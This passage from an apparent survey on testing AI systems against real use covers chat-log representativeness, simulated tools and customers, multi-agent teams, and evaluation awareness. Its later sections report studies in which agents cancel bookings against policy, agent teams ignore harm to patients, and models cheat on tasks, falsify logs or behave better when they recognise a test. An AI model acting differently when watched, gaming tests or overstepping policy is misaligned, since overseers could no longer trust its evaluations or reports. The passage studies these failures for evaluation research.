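The location data fit the second reason. Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, account for 30% of WildChat. The third reason also has good evidence behind it. An OpenAI filter flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat as unsafe, about twice the share in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and most of the flagged messages were sexual. Zhao and colleagues found 3,903 copies of one well-known prompt for getting the model to write erotica, from only 211 users. A random sample of conversations would include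 many from these users and might make their tastes look more widespread than they are.

Heavy users are a problem throughout the collection. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites research that found them much more dominant in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses from it that had produced 677,000 conversations, an average of more than 200 each. The remaining addresses averaged about 1.4. The later months also contain huge spikes in daily traffic, much of which apparently isn't conversation. An auditor who wants more recent data than the 2024 release therefore can't assume that the newest months reflect ordinary use.

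Researchers often narrow the collection further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with the 478,498 English transcripts, fewer than half of the total, and dropped those that WildChat marks as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, along with those in which the model refused at once. These are reasonable choices for studying failures that users don't notice, but the results leave out Russian speakers and people whom the model turned away. Narrowing the collection can also help researchers study a particular group. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) selected 37,845 Australian conversations, enough to study one country's uses and languages separately.

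#### Donated histories

Some researchers recruit users, ask about their backgrounds, and have them download and donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, donated theirs. The data include the files participants had uploaded and whether they had a paid subscription, neither of which an auditor can get from WildChat. But the researchers promised not to share the histories and to delete them within three years of finishing the project, so nobody else can use them to test a model.

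Donors are not a cross-section of the public either. *From Information to Delegation* (2026) collected ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,499 Americans and 3,805 Indians, and compared the American group with census figures:

| | Donors in the US | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 52.0% | 30.2% |

The sample also had too few people who were unemployed, retired or looking after a home. The researchers reply that the general population is the wrong comparison because chatbot users are younger. That is fair if the aim is to study current users. But a government planning an AI service for everyone who claims a benefit would need to know about older people too. It could reweight the donors by age, but this works only if the older donors resemble the older people who didn't take part.

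The word "representative" raises the same difficulty. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) uses it for a collection in which most participants use AI often, and in which people aged 18 to 34 and those with degrees are especially common. Here the word means representative of frequent AI users. The collection's conversations are also much longer than WildChat's, with a most common length of six to eight turns instead of two, so the two collections would give quite different pictures of a normal conversation.

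*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donated chat histories from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, is more explicit about its gaps. Its donors came through Clickworker, a website for small paid tasks, and are less likely than adults in general to have salaried office jobs. The researchers therefore expect their data to understate work use and to show a different mix of it, with more job applications and messages to clients. They also note that the data leave out people who reach AI through WhatsApp, a search engine or Gemini.

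Workplace use is a gap in nearly all of these records. Companies have good reasons not to let staff paste contracts into a free public chatbot, and OpenAI leaves its Enterprise customers out of its replays. Disability is even harder to study. *ThoughtTrace* doesn't include it among the traits it lists, and *From Information to Delegation* didn't include it when comparing its donors with the census. Someone who dictates messages or listens to replies through a screen reader may have trouble with a long table, and a grader reading the transcript would probably not notice the problem.

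### Groups that an average can hide

Missing users matter mainly if models serve some people worse than others. In that case, a small group can get poor results without much effect on the overall rate.

Suppose that 5% of the replies in a log go to people writing in a language the model handles poorly. The model fails these people 6% of the time and everyone else 1% of the time. A new version doubles the failure rate for these people but halves it for everyone else.

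| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for the majority | 1% | 0.5% |
| Failure rate for the minority | 6% | 12% |
| Overall, if the minority is 5% of use | 1.25% | 1.08% |
| Overall, if the minority is 20% of use | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A replay of the log would show a small improvement. In a country where the minority makes up 20% of users, the same update would raise failures by 40%.

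The obvious remedy is to report results separately for each group, which requires knowing who belongs to each one. An auditor can divide WildChat by language and country, but not by age, schooling or disability. Donated histories include some of this information but cover far fewer people. Among 300 donors, a group that makes up 5% has 15 people, so one or two unusual users could skew its results.

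Even a clear difference between groups in a log could have several causes. If older users get more wrong answers, the model may be responding badly to the way they write, or they may be asking harder questions. A controlled test can separate these causes by keeping the question the same and changing only the dialect, the spelling or what the user says about themselves. But somebody has to invent the users for such a test, and they may not resemble real ones. Nubank's artificial customers wrote far more than its real ones, and artificial older users may be just as unrealistic.

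### People who leave no record

The people a system serves worst may soon disappear from its logs. Suppose 1,000 people try a chatbot. A hundred get a useless first answer and leave, while the other 900 send 50 messages each. The log then holds 45,100 messages, of which the people who left wrote 100. They are 10% of the users but wrote only 0.2% of the messages, and they are absent from the next month's log. A replay that samples messages evenly, as OpenAI's does, would include very few of theirs.

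People who stopped using a model could matter a great deal to a forecast. If the next model fixes whatever drove them away, some may return with requests that the old log barely contains.

WildChat also has no conversations from people who refused its agreement, because users had to accept it before they could reach the chat window. A count of people who closed the page would show how many refused but not what they would have asked. They may well have had the most private questions. WildChat's many sexual requests show that anonymity reassured some people, but someone who wants help with a medical report or a tax dispute has more to lose from publication, because the details could identify them.

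A third group had no access because the service wasn't available in their country, their employer blocked it, or they had no suitable phone. Reweighting the records can't make up for the absence of any of these people.

Donated chat histories also leave out people who gave up on ChatGPT or never started using it. *How People Use ChatGPT* required its participants to be active users, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* recruited people who said they used it. To find the non-users, a researcher has to start with a list of people, such as a bank's customers or a town's residents, and ask those who don't use it why. A pilot could then give some of them access, with help if they need it, and record what they try to do. This would be slower and more expensive than downloading a million transcripts, but no number of transcripts can show why people don't use the system.

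### Whether test authors name what is missing

Readers can allow for missing groups more easily if a test's builders say which groups are missing. Two recent audits are relevant to how often builders do this, but neither audit's headline figures are enough to answer the question.

For the review *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts read and coded 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% chose any of their items at random, while 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get and another 27.0% did so in part. The review illustrates the problem with such data using a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score on them doesn't predict how a model will cope with larger numbers.

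About half of the articles (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because two experts who coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference.

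Its checklist has items for acknowledging any "excluded aspects" of what authors are measuring and for describing the people who rate the answers, but none for stating which users or settings the test leaves out. An author could follow every item when writing up a medical advice benchmark and never mention that all the patients in it write fluent English.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on how to evaluate AI and combined the recommendations into a long reporting checklist. One question on the checklist is "What use contexts, populations, or deployment settings are not well represented", and another is how the tested version differs from the deployed system. They also built a public database that gathers published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and shows what information is missing.

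The typical benchmark in this database has only 10.7% of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues look for, or about 3 of 28 fields. Much of that low figure reflects how the database works. Many of the fields come from a "benchmark card", a summary that a language model writes from the benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card are 93% complete and the rest are 11% complete. An author may have carefully described a benchmark's gaps in a paper that has not yet been turned into a card.

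A high score doesn't show that the author named the missing groups either. The closest fields on a card are a free-text field for limitations and a list of unsuitable uses. An author could fill in the limitations field with two sentences about the risk that models have memorised the answers, without saying which patients or languages the test lacks.

The database is more informative about test conditions. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test is missing for 96.5% of results, and no agent result includes both an evaluation plan and the limits on what the agent could use. Where a developer and an outside group both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers recorded none of the basic settings and the outside groups recorded 16.6% of them. Without these details, a reader can't tell how closely the test resembled the product, let alone whether it included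 the right users.

Some authors name the gaps without a form to fill in. *How People Use ChatGPT* identifies the people who reach AI by other routes, and Williams and colleagues list the kinds of traffic they excluded. Both are studies of real use, where it is natural to ask whose use is being studied. Authors who write their own test questions can more easily forget to ask this, and they would have to choose a target population before they could answer.

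## Simulating the tools, people and other agents around a system

A record of past conversations is enough to test what a chatbot writes next. An agent is harder to test because it also edits files, changes bookings and sends messages, and its next step depends on what those actions changed. Suppose a user asked a coding agent in March to fix a failing program. To replay the request in June, a tester needs the March code with the bug still in it, along with any web pages and services the agent consulted, but the conversation log holds only fragments of these.

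Williams and colleagues note that one coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and rebuilding everything those calls touched is often impractical. Letting the candidate model act on live systems would be worse, since it might leak private data or damage something during the test. Testers therefore simulate the tools, the users and the other agents.

### Tools that a second model imitates

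In OpenAI's tool simulator, a second model makes up the tools' replies. When the candidate runs a command or queries a service, this model writes what would have come back. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, drawn from those whose code they could fully recover. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- **The original session.** If the candidate makes the same call as the old model did, it gets the same result, and a similar call gets a plausible variation. This also preserves accidents such as a service that was briefly down, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
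- **The code as it stood.** Commands that need no network can run for real in a sealed copy of the code from that moment.
- **A database of past calls and replies.** Examples from other sessions show what a given tool's replies usually look like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulating model can look up what a query would probably have returned.

The original session is less useful when the candidate takes a different path from the old model, which is when testers most want to know what happens. Read-only access is also limited because the real data doesn't reflect changes the agent makes in the simulation. If the agent cancels a meeting and then checks the calendar, the real calendar still shows the meeting, so the simulating model has to keep track of the cancellation and leave the meeting out of its response.

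To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session and two versions of its final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

This means the simulation left almost no clue that this judge could use in a single turn. Another judge might do better, since the judge here, GPT-5.4, had also written the simulated replies and could overlook its own habits. The team did make the test harder by improving the judge's instructions as well as the simulator's over eight rounds. Comparing final turns would not reveal inconsistencies that build up over a hundred calls.

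A simulated reply can also be convincing but false. If the candidate's change broke the program, a message that all the tests passed looks as natural as a report of the failure, but the agent then never has to deal with the failure. Running commands in a real copy of the code prevents this for local work, but not for outside services. Also, because a score near 50% is an average, it would hardly change if one session in a hundred were clearly unrealistic, even if those were the sessions in which the agent tried to delete a customer database.

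A more useful check, also used for chat replays, is to have a model redo its own conversations. When GPT-5.4 redid its own Codex sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. This is good evidence that simulated tools can reproduce real rates of misbehaviour in coding work inside OpenAI, but it doesn't show that a simulation of a bank's tools would do the same.

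### Models that play the customer

In most benchmarks for agents that talk to customers, another model plays the customer. The best-known example is tau-bench, from 2024, which has 115 tasks for a shop's assistant and 50 for an airline's. In each task, the model playing the customer gets a written goal, such as returning an order. The agent gets a database, tools for changing it and the company's policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the expected state and, where the task calls for it, whether the agent gave the customer the right information.

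In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) points out that the simulated customer in tau-bench is instructed to end the conversation only when the goal is met. The customer can't lose interest or decide to keep a pair of shoes it had planned to return.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 models in the same role. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8%. The simulated customers tended to supply every detail at once and to stay polite when the agent made mistakes. Short messages made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's.

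Four models trained specially to imitate users or human conversation had the opposite effect, and agents succeeded less often with them than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism. So a simulated customer can make an agent look worse as well as better, and a lower score doesn't show that a test is more lifelike.

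Using a more capable model doesn't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Naous and colleagues that better assistants do not make better simulated users. Also in 2025, Dou and colleagues found that simulators agreed more closely with human ratings when given a profile of the user. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one model's prompt to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human while its overall match to humans got worse.

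#### Groups that simulated customers represent badly

The people in that study were mostly English speakers in the United States. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited more widely, with about 40 people in most groups. They gave each person four of 18 tau-bench shop tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer was spread evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%.

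With American participants, the agent's average success rate was 45.2%, close to the average with simulated customers, but the simulation underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39% of the time with people.

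Chance may explain part of the first difference, because "never" meant five failures in five attempts, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance is a much weaker explanation for the second difference.

The calibration gap in this table is the average distance, in percentage points, between the human and simulated success rates across the six difficulty levels.

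| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Calibration gap | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

With around 27 conversations per level in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of several points, so the differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria mean little. The difference between the two American dialects is better supported because the researchers tested it across three age groups. Across all ages, the gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded at 39.4% of the first group's tasks and 50.6% of the second's. Among people over 55, the success rates were 33.4% and 52.1%, though only 22 speakers of African American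 Vernacular English were in that age group.

A developer who tested only with simulated customers would see none of this and might also fix the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of the human ones. Most of the human failures began with the customer, who had misunderstood the task or done only part of it. Real customers will do that too, and an agent could save some of those conversations by asking a good question at the right moment.

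The model that plays the customer also affects the results. With the agent unchanged, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the success rate across all 115 shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. A company that changed both the agent and the simulated customer between two tests could easily mistake such a gain for an improvement in the agent.

#### Customers who do not want to buy

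The participants in both studies were playing a role. Someone paid to pretend to return a pair of shoes has no reason to give up, so even simulated users that matched these participants perfectly would not represent customers who lose interest.

Chen instead used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model generated the customer's next message from everything said so far. A second model then rated the real and generated messages on a five-step scale from resisting (0) to deciding to buy (4).

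The simulated messages were on average only 0.09 steps keener than the real ones for customers who eventually bought, but 0.40 steps keener for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1% of their messages, compared with 13.5% for simulated ones. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient removed most of the average error, but only by making the simulated buyers too reluctant, and the model still failed to predict which customers were about to lose interest.

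The title's claim that simulated customers never walk away goes a little beyond this evidence. The study compared simulated and real customers only at points where the real customer wrote back, so it measured reluctance in messages, not departures. A simulator that must always produce a message would presumably do even worse when a real customer goes silent. Testing a sales agent on simulated customers could make pressure look more effective than it is. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be weighing the offer, compared with 45% of real ones.

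#### Passing for human

Special training has since made simulated users much more realistic, at least in how they write. In *TRACER* (2026), people picked out the real user over 98% of the time against a general-purpose model, but only 49.5% of the time against a model trained for the role. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that its trained simulator passed a naturalness check in 71.8% of conversations, compared with 10.2% for the best general model. Judges in *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark built from coding sessions, mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time.

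But a simulated user can sound entirely human while approving a web page that doesn't load. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in a simulated user, such as pursuing the wrong goal, accepting broken work or favouring one agent, and tested whether four published sets of measures detected them. Two sets detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the fourth, adapted from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, detected none. On the best measure in the VISTA set, groups of simulated users that approved broken work almost always scored higher than normal groups.

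The researchers' own set of measures caught all ten faults, though they designed it with those faults in mind. They also counted a fault as caught if any one measure dropped, which favours sets with many measures. Even their measures of group behaviour missed simulated users who stopped too early, because the ordinary simulated users wrote more messages than real people do and cutting them short made them look more realistic.

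In a comparison of six simulators on 351 real sessions, the simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like the original users. A team that only wants to choose between two agents might therefore pick a different simulator from a team that wants to forecast a failure rate.

### Judges that disagree about the same episode

Tests with realistic tools and customers still need a way to judge whether the agent did its job. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran agents through 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, and scored every episode in four ways. The first was the benchmark's own check of the final database. The second was a model that read the conversation, and the third was the same model when also given the company's policy. The fourth was a simple rule that compared whether the task required a database change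 with whether the agent made one.

The model judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it was given the same episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's check in only 56.2% of episodes. In one case, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended pleasantly, and the judge passed the episode.

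Human reviewers confirmed 11 episodes with a forbidden change of this kind. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version, and giving it the policy made no real difference. Without the policy, a stronger model passed six. With it, the stronger model failed all 11, but it also wrongly failed most of the episodes that the agent had handled correctly.

The simple rule caught all 11 without using a model, but it relied on the benchmark's answer key, which records whether each task should lead to a change. A live service has no such key. The rule would also pass an agent that cancelled the wrong booking, as long as the task called for some change.

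Asking the customers wouldn't settle the matter either. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, people rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed tau-bench's automatic check as successful. Some may have been right, since the check accepts only one final state. But a customer will probably also be pleased when the agent makes a cancellation that the policy forbids. This is one more reason to score a forecast and its outcome in the same way.

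### Several agents at once

Most tests involve one agent, but companies increasingly use teams of agents, and people's personal agents interact through shared calendars, codebases and shopping carts. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that, on 12 tasks, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but followed ethical guidelines less well.

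In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average to $1,445, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

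In one version, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's, which meant missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The drop was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models.

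The models ranked differently on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models lost between 12 and 17. So good results from a single agent, or from a team on another task, did not predict how a team would behave.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. The programmers focused on their own modules, ran the finished program less often, and more often ignored or explained away the harm they saw. Statistically, whether anyone tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap. That figure may be somewhat inflated because the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run turned out, though it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the link was clear for only one model.

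Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any file. On the news task, even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

The researchers used only Claude models and chose tasks on which the earlier study had already found a gap. The results therefore show that teams can be much less safe than their members, but not how often this happens.

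#### Agents that serve different people

Those teams had a common employer, but Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users compete for something scarce. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared a team, in which each user had an agent and the agents could message each other, with one coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for two of the five models.

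| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget (share of best possible value) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code (share of best possible value) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic (urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked) | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

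The causes varied. With the shared budget, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, which a test with two or three agents would not have revealed. In the group bookings, the user's request was nearly always delivered to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message had entered its context.

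Small details of the setting mattered too. Teams running on GPT-5.6-sol were 4 points behind the coordinator when patients explained their whole problem in one call to the clinic, but 36 points behind when the same kind of information arrived over several calls. A tester who wrote only complete requests would have concluded that the teams worked almost as well as a single agent.

Every scenario creates a shortage on purpose, and the coordinator has the advantage of seeing all the requests together, so these gaps shouldn't be read as forecasts for ordinary use. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows more clearly why individual tests are not enough. Groups of nine agents chose which service to send their requests to. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and varied within others.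 The researchers used the same prompts in both conditions and changed only how they were grouped. Two models chose each service about as often in one condition as in the other, but the groups with mixed numbers left much less capacity unused. Testing the agents one at a time would have given the same result for both conditions.

People may avoid some of these problems because they differ from one another. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents given the same warning reacted the same way, which left the whole group worse off, while people's choices varied more. Replacing a few hundred drivers with copies of one model could therefore cause a jam that testers would not predict from a test of the model or from past traffic records.

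Testing groups of agents takes a lot of compute. One run of 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens, and a thorough tester would also vary the team's size and mix different companies' models. The available remedies depend on who controls the system. A company can put one of its own agents in charge of the others. A restaurant booking site can't do that with its customers' agents, but it can change its own software. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group bookings with a checkout that stayed locked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5's teams honoured the request 73.1% of the time, compared with 45.5% when they tried again without the lock.

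## Whether models behave the same way in tests as in use

Even in a test with realistic requests, tools and customers, a model may recognise the test and behave better or worse than it does in use. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness, a term that covers both a model's ability to recognise a test and any reasoning it does about being in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model might behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has concluded that nothing it does in a simulation has real consequences.

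### Three measures of evaluation awareness

The most direct method is to give a detector, often the same model in a fresh session, a whole conversation and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures the ability to tell the two apart, which the model may never use unless someone asks.

Stated awareness is a closer measure of what happens during an actual test. A monitor, usually another model, reads the tested model's chain of thought and flags any unprompted remark that it is being tested.

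Researchers can also count how often a model reasons about whoever grades or oversees its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this "metagaming", after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose a move inside it. A model that reasons about whether hidden tests will check its code is metagaming, even if its reasoning takes no position on whether the job is real. The model may also be wrong about what the grader wants.

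### The GPT-5.2 comparison

Williams and colleagues applied all three measures to GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, in replays where GPT-5.2 rewrote the last reply in its own conversations, and in a range of ordinary evaluations. Separate runs of GPT-5.2 served as the detector.

| Source of conversations | Classed as a test when asked | States that this is an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
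| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

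The detector classed nearly every ordinary evaluation as a test, mostly because of obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. When it mistook real traffic for tests, people were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Since some real requests look like tests, designers of realistic evaluations should aim for the detector to flag them as often as it flags real traffic, here about 5% of the time, rather than never.

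The four zeros are unsurprising because the last four evaluations test ability, while the monitor looked for remarks about a test of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend).

The 26.8% for scheming tests, which check whether a model deceives people or secretly works against them, comes mostly from one dataset. Williams and colleagues pooled 15 datasets, and one on sabotaging safety evaluations supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 conversations. GPT-5.2 stated awareness in 43.68% of those. In the other 14 datasets combined, the rate works out at about 1.8%, still a hundred times the rate in real traffic. In eight of the datasets it was zero, although the detector identified almost every conversation in them as a test, so a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it.

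Replay came much closer to real traffic on every measure, but it wasn't identical. GPT-5.2 stated awareness about 54 times in 299,000 real conversations and about 21 times in 300,000 replays. This was also an easy test of replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations that already contained its own replies. Williams and colleagues have one result for the harder case, in which a candidate continues an older model's conversations. They used GPT-5.2's conversations to forecast that GPT-5.4 would state awareness in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies. The observed rate was 2.2, down from 10.3 for GPT-5.2.

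### What a detection rate depends on

The standard earlier study is *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025), in which Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real conversations. Li and colleagues report its best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model did worse than a simple human baseline.

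Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest release scored highest within each of the three closed model families.

GPT-5.2's figures above correspond to an AUROC of about 0.97, which seems at odds with these lower scores. Much of the difference is probably because the studies used different kinds of real conversations. Williams and colleagues compared evaluations with ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which rarely resembles a coding benchmark. In the study by Li and colleagues, over 40% of the real transcripts came from agents, mostly in coding sessions, and such transcripts are much easier to confuse with a test.

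The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two benchmarks of practical work, GPT-5.4 almost never answered "test" when asked about the motive for the conversation, but did so at least 89% of the time when asked where the same conversations came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark can contain a practical task. But a developer who asked only about motive would have concluded that the tests looked like real use to the model.

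How realistic a conversation seems to a model also depends on which model wrote the replies. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real coding sessions, and all six rated those by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect persisted even after the judging model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of a session. This matters for outsiders who replay WildChat with another company's model, because they replace only the final reply and the earlier replies keep the old model's style.

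Models can still suspect a test after being told that they are in real use. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models with a system prompt to that effect put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the estimates further.

Not every sign of a test is a flaw in the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between models recognising a test because of the task and because of the environment. A model may well take an exam question for a test whether a student pastes it into ChatGPT or an evaluator uses it, so its behaviour should match in both cases. A suspiciously empty inbox is different, because real users' inboxes aren't empty. To tell the two causes apart, the institute collected real tasks from its own staff's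 use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Recognition that a model does not state

Stated awareness, where a model says it is being tested, is the easiest measure to collect during a test, and developers already act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested.

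A low rate of stated test awareness is harder to interpret than a high one. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many and mentioned them less often.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found a similar ambiguity in OpenAI's o3. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing out its reasoning about the grader.

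A model may recognize a test without saying so, and researchers can look for signs of this in its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of each of six models. At the best layer, the probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that it affects their behavior. Probing also requires access to a model's internals, which outsiders seldom have for commercial models.

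### Tests that make a model look safer than it is

Researchers can test whether models behave differently when they recognise an evaluation by changing the cues and keeping the task the same. *WARP* did this with agents that browse the web and may come across hostile instructions hidden in a page. On one benchmark, adding an explicit statement that this was an evaluation cut the attacks' success rate by 10.9 percentage points. An unrelated statement of the same length did not, so the extra text alone can't explain the fall.

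Removing a model's awareness of being tested can have the reverse effect. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased after researchers removed the remarks about testing from a model's reasoning. In both experiments, the model behaved better when it had a reason to think it was being tested.

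In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

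### Tests that make a model look worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. Their study, for OpenAI, examined how agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared each model's success rate in evaluations with its success rate on real decisions that tested a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the evaluations, some substantially.

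The gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether this explained the gap by changing what they told the agents. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions.

Suppose an agent is told to clear out old files and finds a notice that another team still uses one of them. The agent may delete the file if it thinks it is being tested for persistence, but will probably stop and ask if it thinks it is being tested for caution. In real work it doesn't have to guess what an examiner wants, so it is more likely to treat the notice as real.

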